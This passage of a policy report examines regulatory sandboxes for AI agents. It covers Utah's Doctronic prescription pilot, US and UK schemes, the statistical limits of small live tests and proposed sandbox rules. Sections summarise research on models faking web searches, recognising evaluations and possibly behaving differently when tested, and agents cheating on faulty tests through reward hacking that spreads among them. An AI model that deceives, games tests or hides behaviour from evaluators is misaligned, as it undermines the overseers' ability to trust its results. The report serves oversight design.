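Utah's scheme is separate from the state's legal services sandbox. A company signs a regulatory mitigation agreement with the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and whichever agency enforces the rule in question. The agreement must limit how the product is used and specify safeguards, reporting and what the company tells consumers. It lasts up to 12 months and can be extended twice, for a year each time. The state can end the agreement at any time and must audit the company during the agreement.

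An agreement can relax a rule without removing it. Utah made its first agreement in December 2024 with ElizaChat, whose app is meant to improve teenagers' mental wellness. If the app held conversations that only a licensed therapist may have, the company had 30 days to correct the problem, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, created a sandbox where companies can test AI for up to 36 months without some of the licences they would normally need. The attorney general cannot pursue them for breaking a waived rule during the test. The Act's own prohibitions still apply, including its ban on AI designed to incite self-harm. Participants must report every quarter on performance, risks and consumer feedback. The law firm Hooper Lundy lists Arizona and Delaware as other states with sandbox schemes.

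### An AI system that renews prescriptions

Utah has the closest example so far of a supervised test of an autonomous agent outside finance. Since January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is signed despite its title.

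The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a prescription database for a more recent dose or schedule. It then asks whether the medicine is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or if the information conflicts, it passes the case to a physician.

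The system cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of about 190 permitted drugs still included some that could seriously harm the wrong patient, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician, and patients can ask for a human review.

Human checks are supposed to become lighter in three phases:

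| Phase | Patients in the original agreement | Physicians' role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Review every renewal afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | Review 5–10% of renewals each month |

In the Mills Review's terms, the physician starts as an approver and ends as an observer. The move from phase 1 to phase 2 matters most, because a patient could then take the medicine before any physician has reviewed the decision.

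Utah has already made that step harder. The original agreement required only 250 patients in total, whatever their medicine, so the system could have begun renewing blood thinners on its own after physicians had checked mostly allergy tablets. Each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions separately, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The original drug list has at least nine classes, so if the groups match those classes, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group has passed that step.

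### Who answers for a bad renewal?

Utah's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions without a licence. It also agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being named on a renewal that relied on the AI system, as long as the physician had not dealt directly with the patient. However, the office describes the named physician as the accountable practitioner behind every order, even though in phase 3 that physician might never see most of the renewals issued in their name.

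Patients can still sue, and Doctronic must have insurance for harm caused by AI or be able to pay claims itself. But Stanford law professor Michelle Mello wrote in a commentary that the contract was unclear about who would be accountable for an injury, TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports. Utah has since had Doctronic clarify liability in its terms and conditions, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, which also lists Mello as a member of the state's advisory group.

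The trial also depends on federal regulators leaving it alone, which Utah cannot guarantee. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

### What the first results measured

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes results that Utah published in May 2026 from the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

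The 91% figure is fairer because second physicians apparently saw only the cases that the first had not approved, so their opinions could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If they had checked a sample of approved renewals, they might have objected to some. Per 1,000 requests, the system would recommend about 720 renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of these, and neither physician would support about 22.

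The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a fainting spell, the reviewing physician could approve the renewal without knowing about it, and the case would count as agreement. Access to the patient's existing health records would help catch such omissions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require such access, and the state later listed better use of health records among its improvements to the trial.

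The system was also sometimes too cautious. Physicians thought 31% of the cases it escalated to them did not need escalating. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients who need their medicine, but it would also change the system that physicians had been checking. The agreement does not require the count of reviewed cases to restart after such a change.

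Doctronic's agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum. In a later trial, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, must achieve more than 98% agreement in its first phase and more than 99% in its second, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's early results would have failed that standard on either figure.

About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of a serious safety incident. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also reports that outside testers had found weaknesses a hostile user might exploit, and that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. People were checking every decision, as in the FCA's tests of automated advice, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence about how the system would perform without those checks.

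### Doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial's immediate suspension in April. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board argued that each renewal requires a clinical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the medicine still works. Patients whose prescriptions continue without that judgement could stay on poor treatment for years.

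The state refused the next day. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) said that practising medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch and that physicians were still checking every renewal. This answers the board's objection well for phase 1, but the objection is stronger for the later phases, which are the purpose of the trial.

Other critics questioned the evidence. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) pointed out that the system launched with little evidence of its performance. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the system's treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. The company's founders were among the researchers, and urgent-care tasks such as treating a sore throat differ from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart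 drug. The American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. Two physicians can miss the same problem, and the rates do not measure what happens to patients afterwards.

The state seems to have acted on some of the criticism. In March, Stanford Law School found no plans for an independent evaluation or for sharing findings publicly. The state has since published results, started an independent evaluation and set up a working group with the medical board. It has also removed the drugs butalbital and flecainide from the list.

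Doctronic was still in phase 1 in August 2026, and its agreement ran until October. It is unclear whether the state has extended it. If the agreement ends, the ordinary rules apply again, and Doctronic has 30 days to report any harm, complaints and lawsuits.

Meanwhile, Utah has authorised AI systems to do more. One from Nolla Health can diagnose mild acne and recommend creams, which goes beyond renewing a physician's existing prescriptions. The safeguards are also stricter. Two independent physicians must approve every prescription at first, and a severe adverse event returns the whole system to full human review. Utah is therefore learning to write better agreements, but it is moving to riskier tasks before its first prescription trial has shown how an AI system performs without prior approval.

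### Senator Cruz's bill

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It had not passed by January 2026, when Kraus analysed it in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (2026), and it does not appear to have become law since. The bill would let a company request a waiver or modification of federal regulations that impede its AI product. According to Akin's *Chair Cruz Introduces “Sandbox” Bill/AI Framework* (2025), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate the requests with the agencies responsible for the rules, and Congress would receive regular reports.

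The applicant would have to explain the benefits to consumers or the economy, the foreseeable risks and how it would reduce them. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* reports that each waiver could last two years and be renewed for up to ten years in total. Participants would have to tell the public that they were in the sandbox. Utah, by contrast, forbids Doctronic to mention its agreement in advertising without permission. Customers learn from disclosure that different rules apply, but after Payactiv, a regulator should expect some companies to present their place in the sandbox as the regulator's recommendation.

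Supporters argue that federal agencies wrote many of their rules before anyone imagined current AI products, and that these rules can block a useful product without protecting anyone. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework* reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, welcomed the bill as a way to remove barriers to developing and adopting AI. Cruz also sees lighter regulation as a way to compete with China. Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025) reports that he told a hearing a sandbox "is not a free pass" because people who build or use AI would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else.

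The consumer group Public Citizen opposed the bill, arguing that it would risk people's safety to benefit companies that regulation has not held back. The disagreement is partly about which rules companies would ask to have waived. The bill would allow requests to waive safety tests as well as duties to keep paper records, and waiving a safety test would worry many more people. The ten-year limit is also long for an experiment. Canada's crypto platforms had waivers for less time, and their regulators still struggled to replace the waivers with general rules.

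### The UK's AI Growth Lab

The government would need new powers from Parliament before the AI Growth Lab could suspend any rules for a pilot. Baroness Lloyd said in March 2026 that responses to DSIT's consultation would inform legislation the government intends to introduce. In June, Narayan still described the scheme as something that "would" exist.

The UK government has considered running a single AI Growth Lab for the whole economy or having regulators run separate labs for their own sectors, according to RPC's *UK proposes AI Growth Lab*. A central lab could handle a product that falls under several regulators, such as an agent that books medical appointments and pays for them. Specialist regulators would probably be better at spotting what could go wrong in each part of such a product.

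The law firm Wiggin explains that if a pilot went well, ministers could make the rule change permanent through secondary legislation, which receives less scrutiny from Parliament than an Act. A pilot of one carefully supervised product could therefore loosen the rule for every firm in the market, including competitors whose products had not been tested.

The government proposes "red lines" in law around rules that no pilot could suspend, such as those protecting consumers, safety, fundamental rights, workers and intellectual property. Responsible AI UK, an academic research programme, wants the law to permanently bar pilots from suspending these and other protections, including data protection and environmental standards. It also recommends that the government help firms understand existing rules through advice services, to avoid "risk washing".

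Strict red lines would limit the rules the Lab could suspend for firms. For example, a rule that customers must confirm each payment protects them, but it is also the main obstacle for a bill-paying agent. If the red lines covered this rule, the firm would have to test its agent with the confirmations in place. Otherwise, the Lab could suspend the rule, and customers would depend on whatever safeguards the firm and its supervisor agreed on instead.

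## Can a limited live test show that an AI agent is safe?

Suppose 500 households use the bill-paying agent for two months. It makes 10,000 payments, and someone checks each one against the original bill and finds no harm. Even this result, the best possible for a test of this size, would be compatible with 300 harmful payments a day once the agent has three million customers, because a small test can easily miss a rare fault.

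### What a clean result rules out

Let p be the chance that any one payment causes harm. If payments are independent of each other, the chance that n payments in a row cause no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who might conclude that an operation was safe because they had not yet seen a disastrous complication.

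For 10,000 payments without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. Three million households with ten bills a month need a million payments a day, so that rate would mean up to 300 failures a day. Whether that is good enough depends on the harm. If the harm is a late payment, the test has shown that the agent does far better than a person who forgets one of 120 bills a year, an error rate of 0.8%. But 300 forged invoices a day, each emptying a savings account, would be a disaster.

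| True rate of harm | Chance that 10,000 payments include at least one harmful one | Harmful payments a day at a million payments a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 |

To lower the bound to one in a million, the firm would need about three million clean payments. That would take 500 households 50 years. A test with 50,000 households would take six months, but it would no longer be small.

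Even these figures are generous, because they treat each payment as a separate trial. If the agent misunderstands one customer's instructions, it may mishandle all of that customer's bills while paying everyone else's correctly. The number of trials is then closer to the 500 customers than to the 10,000 payments, and the bound is 3/500, or 0.6% of customers. Among three million households, that is up to 18,000 in their first two months.

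The true rate may be lower than this upper bound, though, and could even be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should combine a result of zero events with what they already know, because using the 95% bound in later decisions can backfire. A supervisor who treated 0.03% as the actual rate might ban an agent that was safer than the people it replaced.

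Suppose the evidence from similar agents amounts to one harmful payment in 100,000. Adding 10,000 clean payments lowers the estimate to one in 110,000. That is much lower than three in 10,000, but nearly all of the difference comes from the earlier agents. A supervisor would therefore have to check how similar those agents were to the one being tested.

### Right once or right every time

An agent that pays a bill correctly in March may misread the same bill in April, because AI models can give different answers to the same question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and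 closely related versions of a question.

The exam consists of questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores probably understate how well models do on ordinary tasks. The drop from one score to the other is more informative, and so are the types of mistake. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A bill-paying agent needs good visual perception to read photographed bills.

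Kelly and colleagues tested single questions rather than tasks in which an agent takes actions. *EarthRecord* (2026) has similar evidence for agents that analyse satellite images to work out how land has changed. Each agent attempted 226 questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the right conclusion all three times on 193 questions, and only once or twice on another 13. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, was inconsistent on 83.

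A short live test gives such faults few chances to appear. In two months, the agent pays each household's gas bill only twice. If it misreads a particular household's bill a fifth of the time, there is a 64% chance that both payments will be correct.

### The version on sale keeps changing

The bound applies only to the version of the agent that made the payments. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes customer-service agents at Nubank, a digital bank with a large business in Brazil. An agent that handled card deliveries went through ten versions in 212 days, about one every three weeks. The team then developed five versions of that agent's successor in 22 days. During the work, the underlying model changed from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1, then to GPT-5.2, and later to the open-weight model Qwen3.5.

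With a new version every three weeks, a six-month test of the bill-paying agent would cover eight or nine versions. If 500 households made 30,000 payments, each version would have handled about 3,500. A clean record for the final version alone would put an upper bound of almost 0.09% on the risk, compared with 0.01% for a clean record across all 30,000 payments. Pooling the payments is reasonable only if none of the changes affected the risk. Upstart gave up its no-action letter because checking this takes time.

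A new model can also be better overall but much worse at one task. In simulated conversations, Qwen3.5 failed a check on completing the conversation 22.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for the model it was meant to replace. But it failed a check on retrieving information 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the other model. The Nubank team reduced these failures by improving the agent's instructions. In a later live test, the share of customers who finished without asking for human help rose by 8.82 percentage points.

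A new version of a model sometimes introduces a fault that nobody has thought to look for. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied about 1.3 million conversations with ChatGPT, the company's assistant. They found that GPT-5.1 had begun to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. This deception was small, but a similar one in a payments agent might be expensive.

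Williams and colleagues also found that behaviour varied even when the model stayed the same. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during the life of one release than from one release to the next. Changes in the model's instructions and in what people used it for may each explain part of this variation.

### Faults that every copy shares

Suppose the agent sometimes misreads an unfamiliar invoice layout, and the 500 test households have 40 suppliers between them, each with its own layout. Because every household uses the same agent, the test includes only 40 trials for this kind of fault, however many payments the agent makes. Even if the agent read all 40 correctly, it could still misread about 7% of the layouts it encounters later, and one of those might belong to an energy company with millions of customers.

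*HumanSightBench* (2026) suggests that if a bank had another company's model check each payment, the second model would still miss some of these errors. The benchmark tested visual perception in eight models from different families, and all eight failed 461 of the 2,876 items (16%) on all three attempts. These figures predate the addition of results for GPT-6 Astra.

The items come from a demanding test, so the 16% figure does not estimate how often the models would misread a bill. Two models may still fail on the same smudged digit, so the bank cannot calculate the combined risk by multiplying their error rates. If each missed one forged invoice in a hundred independently, both would miss one in 10,000. But if they always missed the same ones, the second check would not catch any forgeries that the first had missed.

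Shared models also weaken the evidence from separate sandbox tests. If ten start-ups build agents on one company's model and all ten complete their tests without problems, a supervisor learns less than if the agents had nothing in common.

### Other people will try to make the agent fail

The rule of three assumes that future payments will resemble those in the test, but a fraudster can make sure they don't. The fraudster can try a hundred versions of a forged invoice, find one that the agent pays, and send it to every customer. A fault that ordinary bills would trigger once in a million payments could then occur thousands of times in a day.

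Fraudsters also have little reason to attack during the test. The test might cover 500 households with a £300 limit on payments, while the full launch might cover three million with a higher limit. If nobody attacks the agent during the test, that is therefore only weak evidence that it could withstand an attack.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to estimate what a small test misses. The method measures how likely each of a set of queries is to produce a bad response, then uses the most dangerous ones to forecast the risk across far more queries than anyone could test. Small beta tests can supply realistic queries, which is an argument for live testing. But the forecast assumes that past queries are representative of later ones, which is no longer true when an attacker uses a new method.

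Another approach, mentioned in the same work, is to search deliberately for inputs that cause the rare behaviour. In Utah, outside testers found weaknesses in the prescription-renewal system even though the state had no reports of serious safety incidents. Ordinary patients had no reason to look for them. A deliberate search can show that an attack works, but if testers find none, a more skilled or patient attacker may still succeed.

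### Does an agent behave better when it recognises a test?

Carmakers have sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI model might do something similar without being programmed to, because models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real conversations and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the company's newest tested model scored higher than its older ones.

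Li and colleagues measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, but not whether they acted on it, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some safety evaluations. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that remarked on being tested refused more requests and received inflated safety scores. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that such remarks had little effect on what reasoning models did.

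A model's written reasoning may not show whether it has noticed that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open-weight models. The internal activity of all six differed between tests and ordinary conversations, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions showed no sign that it had noticed the test. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess how well one leading model behaved, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

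This is a stronger objection to laboratory tests than to sandboxes. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labeled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. In a live test the customers and their bills are real, so the agent has much less evidence that it is being tested.

The agent may still detect signs that it is being tested. Its instructions might mention a trial, or it might encounter a £300 payment limit and a person approving every payment. Williams and colleagues warn that even small differences from normal use can reveal a test. An agent that behaves well under these conditions might behave differently when the sandbox test ends and the firm removes them.

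### Agents that learn from each other's cheating

A test that follows each household's agent separately also misses how agents affect each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem and tests for its code, including a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions prohibited getting round the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if, for example, its code simply returned the answer the faulty test expected.

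Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat did not reliably stop the next agent from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. The next agent could see the cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that other agents take an accepted cheat as permission and learn a method even from a rejected one.

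Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, with no labels. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, compared with 30% when they posted none.

These percentages may not hold for payments, because every task was a programming problem, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, supplied about 80% of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Agents that work together therefore don't inevitably cheat, and the choice of model matters a great deal.

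A bill-paying service could have the same weakness, though. Suppose its agents share notes on how to handle each supplier, and an automated check accepts any payment with an invoice number. One agent receives a bill without a number and makes one up. The payment goes through, the agent adds the method to the notes, and other agents copy it. If no agent invents a number during a test with 500 households, the test won't show how quickly the practice could spread among three million.

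Small changes to instructions can start the process too. In one of Vaid's comparisons, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when their instructions included an added sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Four of 68 team agents that saw an empty record and were not given that sentence cheated. A firm that added a similar line about which payments its checks accept might consider the change too trivial to report to a supervisor.

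Agents can also do harm together without any of them cheating, for example if a million of them move savings out of the same bank on the same morning.

### What is easier with software than with people

A firm can record every bill an agent reads and every payment it makes, then give the same bills to a new version and compare the results. A regulator cannot repeat a human adviser's week in this way to see whether better training would have changed the advice. The firm can also run thousands of copies of the agent in simulation, where mistakes cost nobody any money. These large advantages partly make up for the weaknesses of a small live test.

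Williams and colleagues tested the replay method on models that OpenAI had already released, to compare its forecasts with what happened in real use. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the newer model write the next reply. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in real use, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. Outsiders could run a rougher version with a public collection of conversations. The average error with that collection was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data.

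The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, and they underestimated by a factor of 21 how often it would misuse the browser as a calculator. Williams and colleagues also point out that a replay of one million conversations is unlikely to reveal a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

Replay is also harder for agents, because a new version may take a step the old one never took, and the recording doesn't contain what would have happened next. For OpenAI's coding agent, Williams and colleagues gave another AI model access to the relevant files and past records and had it invent the missing responses. A detector that saw the real and simulated versions side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would have by guessing. An outside bank's response to an unusual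 payment might be harder to imitate than a file's contents.

Nubank's team used simulated customers to compare 29 set-ups of its card agent in more than 16,000 conversations. A batch of 100 conversations took less than ten minutes. At that speed, three million conversations would take about seven months if the batches ran one after another, and much less if they ran in parallel. By comparison, 500 households would take 50 years to make three million payments.

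Three million clean simulations put a bound on harm only in the simulation, and the real rate could be higher. Nubank's simulated customers were much wordier than its real ones. Customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of real conversations but in only 22% of simulated ones. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst of four versions that Nubank had released, but four is a small number, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator. The simulation also used imitations of any systems the agent could change, so it could not test the consequences of the agent's actions. Those consequences are what matter most for a payments agent, which gives a live test with real banks a clear advantage.

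A firm can also stop all copies of an agent at once and correct them with one update, whereas retraining a thousand human advisers takes months. OpenAI reports that it paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks after several incidents. It then turned the failures into tests and found that improving the model's results on such tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is the company's own account, but it shows how recording failures can help prevent later ones.

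Stopping an agent quickly matters because agents do harm quickly. If an agent makes a million payments a day, a firm that takes an hour to notice a fault will have let about 42,000 payments through.

### Which claims a live test can support

A six-month test with 500 households would give good evidence about whether people can use the product. If 30% of the households gave up while connecting their accounts, that figure would be accurate to within about four percentage points, provided the households were typical of later customers. Simulated customers are a poor substitute because they don't reproduce problems such as boredom and lost passwords.

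The test would also measure common errors fairly well. If a check of all 30,000 payments found 30 mistakes, the true rate would probably be between 0.7 and 1.4 per thousand. A firm could compare that with how often people make mistakes paying their own bills.

Controls are easier still to test, because the firm can trigger them on purpose instead of waiting for an emergency. If the firm switches the agent off 300 times and it stops every time, the firm can be 95% confident that the switch fails no more than 1% of the time. The firm can also try to send payments above the £300 limit and see whether any get through. These results apply only to the system as tested, and a switch that stops 500 agents might be too slow for three million.

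The same test cannot support a claim that the agent almost never empties an account, that criminals cannot manipulate it, or that millions of copies would be safe together. Running the test for a year instead of six months would halve the upper limit on how often rare harm occurs, as long as the agent stayed the same. It would add very little evidence for the other two claims, because the test would still have only 500 households and few criminals would bother to attack them.

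## How could a sandbox for AI agents be made credible?

Most of the failures in the fintech record already have a proposed rule to address them, and regulators have tried several of these rules. Most of the rules are easy to write but harder to apply, and a few would also make a sandbox less attractive to the firms it needs.

### A failing mark set before the test

The FCA's sandbox has no pass mark. Utah's agreement with Doctronic had none either, but the state set minimums in its later agreement with Legion Health. Under a law-and-economics design for AI sandboxes, built around the EU's AI Act, the authority would define exit criteria in advance and might give each system a compliance score.

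A threshold could work well for the bill-paying agent's common mistakes. Suppose the FCA will accept one wrong payment in a thousand, and a six-month test covers 30,000 payments. The FCA could fail any agent that makes 45 or more mistakes. An agent that just meets the standard would make about 30 and would fail through bad luck less than 1% of the time. An agent with twice that error rate would make about 60 and would fail about 98% of the time. The plan would also have to define a mistake, including whether a late payment counts.

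Rare and severe harm needs a different rule, because even a test with no such harm could not rule out a risk of up to one in 10,000 payments. A single event, such as the agent emptying a savings account, should be enough for the firm to stop the agent, and the test should resume only once the regulator understands the cause.

Thresholds work only if the firm reports what happened. Under Utah's general sandbox law, which FindLaw reproduces, the state can remove a firm immediately for failing to report an incident. The main drawback of thresholds is that firms will bargain over them, since every firm will want a loose one. Numerical thresholds are safer than descriptive ones, because Ontario's crypto platforms kept to a numerical cap but did badly on conditions that required judgement.

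### An evaluator the firm does not choose

Two recent proposals for EU sandboxes deal with who runs the tests and how to record the results. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) proposes a procedure in which a technical expert sets up the testing environment and either the expert or the firm runs the tests. Leaving that choice open saves money, but a firm that runs its own tests can influence what the regulator sees.

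*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) presents open-source software that assembles a set of tests for each product and puts the results in a common format, so that authorities in different countries can compare and reuse them. An early pilot, which used only part of the software, led to an observable improvement in the AI system being assessed. However, a common format does not prevent a firm from submitting misleading data.

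A stronger rule would have the regulator appoint the evaluator and charge all applicants a fee to fund the work. For the bill-paying agent, the evaluator would get the payment records from the customers' banks and compare them with the original bills. Checking 30,000 payments at two minutes each would take one person 1,000 hours, or about six months. Checking a random tenth would take less than three weeks but would find only about three of 30 mistakes, too few to judge the agent reliably. Software could clear the obvious matches and leave the doubtful ones to a person. The FCA already chooses the outside company for AI Live Testing, so it would mainly need to let that company, Advai, draw its own sample.

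The sandbox also needs an outside evaluator. IAALS has published a four-part interim evaluation of Utah's legal services sandbox and plans to update it when the pilot ends, although IAALS is an imperfect choice of evaluator because it has links to the scheme. Dardykina writes that in the EU nobody has made a genuine effort to evaluate how well sandboxes work, even though the EU now intends to use them for AI.

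### Publishing refusals, incidents and stopped tests

Utah's legal services regulator used to publish complaints every month. By December 2021, the Innovation Office (2021) had counted seven complaints. Four were about harm, or roughly one for every 3,180 services. The office also judged how firms had responded. A financial regulator could publish a similar table and add how much money customers lost and recovered.

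The table should include how many tests the regulator stopped and why. It should also include how many applicants it refused because their products looked unsafe, since the FCA's most common reasons for refusal are about novelty and need. Knight and Mitchell suggest modelling legal findings on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's no-action letters, which often contain enough analysis to guide other firms.

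Norway's data protection authority publishes a detailed exit report on every project in its sandbox, according to *Learning from Practice* (2025) by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL). CIPL is a think tank within the law firm Hunton and receives funding from more than 85 member companies. Norway's experience suggests that firms will accept publication, though a report on how a firm handles personal data is probably less embarrassing than a report that its agent paid 30 wrong bills. CIPL also finds that fear of bad publicity deters some firms from joining sandboxes.

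### A ban on advertising admission

Many sandboxes require firms to state that admission is not an endorsement, and Knight and Mitchell want all sandboxes to do so. Payactiv's case suggests that regulators also need to police these statements. It would be simpler to enforce a ban on mentioning the sandbox in advertising or to investors until the test ends, after which the firm could refer only to the full published report.

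Customers would still need to be told that they were taking part in a test. The regulator could write the notice itself so that it did not become an advertisement. It would also have to stop praising firms in the press releases that announce their admission.

A ban would discourage some firms from applying. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* lists the chance for companies to position themselves as forerunners in AI development and governance as a benefit of sandboxes, and a ban would deliberately remove it. The remaining applicants would want advice, a licence or a test, which are better reasons for a regulator to spend staff time on them.

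### Compensation

Australia's original sandbox, which ran from 2016 to 2020, let firms test some products without a licence. Knight and Mitchell report that, in return, a firm had to have the resources to compensate customers if something went wrong, give details of its insurance and belong to a dispute resolution scheme. These conditions gave customers a way to claim compensation even though the firm had no licence.

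For the bill-paying agent, the regulator could calculate the amount to set aside from the test plan. With a £300 limit on each payment, 30 separate mistakes could cost at most £9,000. A single fault that misdirected all 5,000 payments in a month could cost £1.5 million, which most start-ups could not set aside. Starting with 100 households would reduce the largest possible monthly loss to £300,000.

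Insurance could cover the rest, but an insurer needs an error rate to set a premium, and nobody has a reliable one before the test. The first firms would therefore pay more or find no cover.

### Retesting after the model changes

A test result can go out of date, and both CIPL's proposal and the law-and-economics design allow for this. CIPL wants the regulator's conclusions to remain valid unless the product changes materially or unforeseen harm appears. Under the law-and-economics design, the firm would provide continuous assurance by recording each version, repeating the tests automatically and watching for a decline in performance.

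"Materially" is hard to apply because a firm may honestly believe that one new sentence in its agent's instructions makes no difference. A better rule would judge the change by its effects. Each new version would process the same 10,000 stored genuine bills and 1,000 forged ones. The agent would return to a small live test if the new version paid a forgery that the old one had refused, or handled more than ten genuine bills differently. A new underlying model would always require a small live test.

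Running the stored bills could take only hours, so routine changes would avoid the delay that led Upstart to give up its no-action letter. The stored set would need regular updates, because suppliers redesign their invoices and criminals invent new frauds. The firm's contract would also have to require its AI supplier to give notice of changes.

### Monitoring after exit and an end date for waivers

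To catch harm that appears too late for an exit report like Utah's, a regulator could require the firm, as a condition of its full licence, to send the same figures again after one year and after three years. This would take little extra work for a firm that already records every payment, but someone at the regulator would have to read the reports and follow up on bad results.

Waivers need a date by which the regulator either turns them into a general rule or ends them. According to Allen, Canada did neither in time. When the crypto platforms were due to leave the sandbox, they still could not comply with securities law, so regulators had to choose between shutting them down and extending their exemptions. By then the platforms had customers and employees who would suffer from a shutdown. Allen expects other sandboxes to face the same pressure to extend exemptions.

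A regulator can enforce an end date more easily when firms can survive it. Nabil notes that the CFPB let its Compliance Assistance Sandbox and its no-action letter programme expire in September 2022. Companies had not needed either programme to stay in business. For a firm that depends on its waiver, the regulator could keep the cap on customer numbers until the general rule is ready, so that the firm never becomes too large to close. However, firms with good products might then have to wait years to grow while the regulator finishes writing the rule.

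### Admission by lottery

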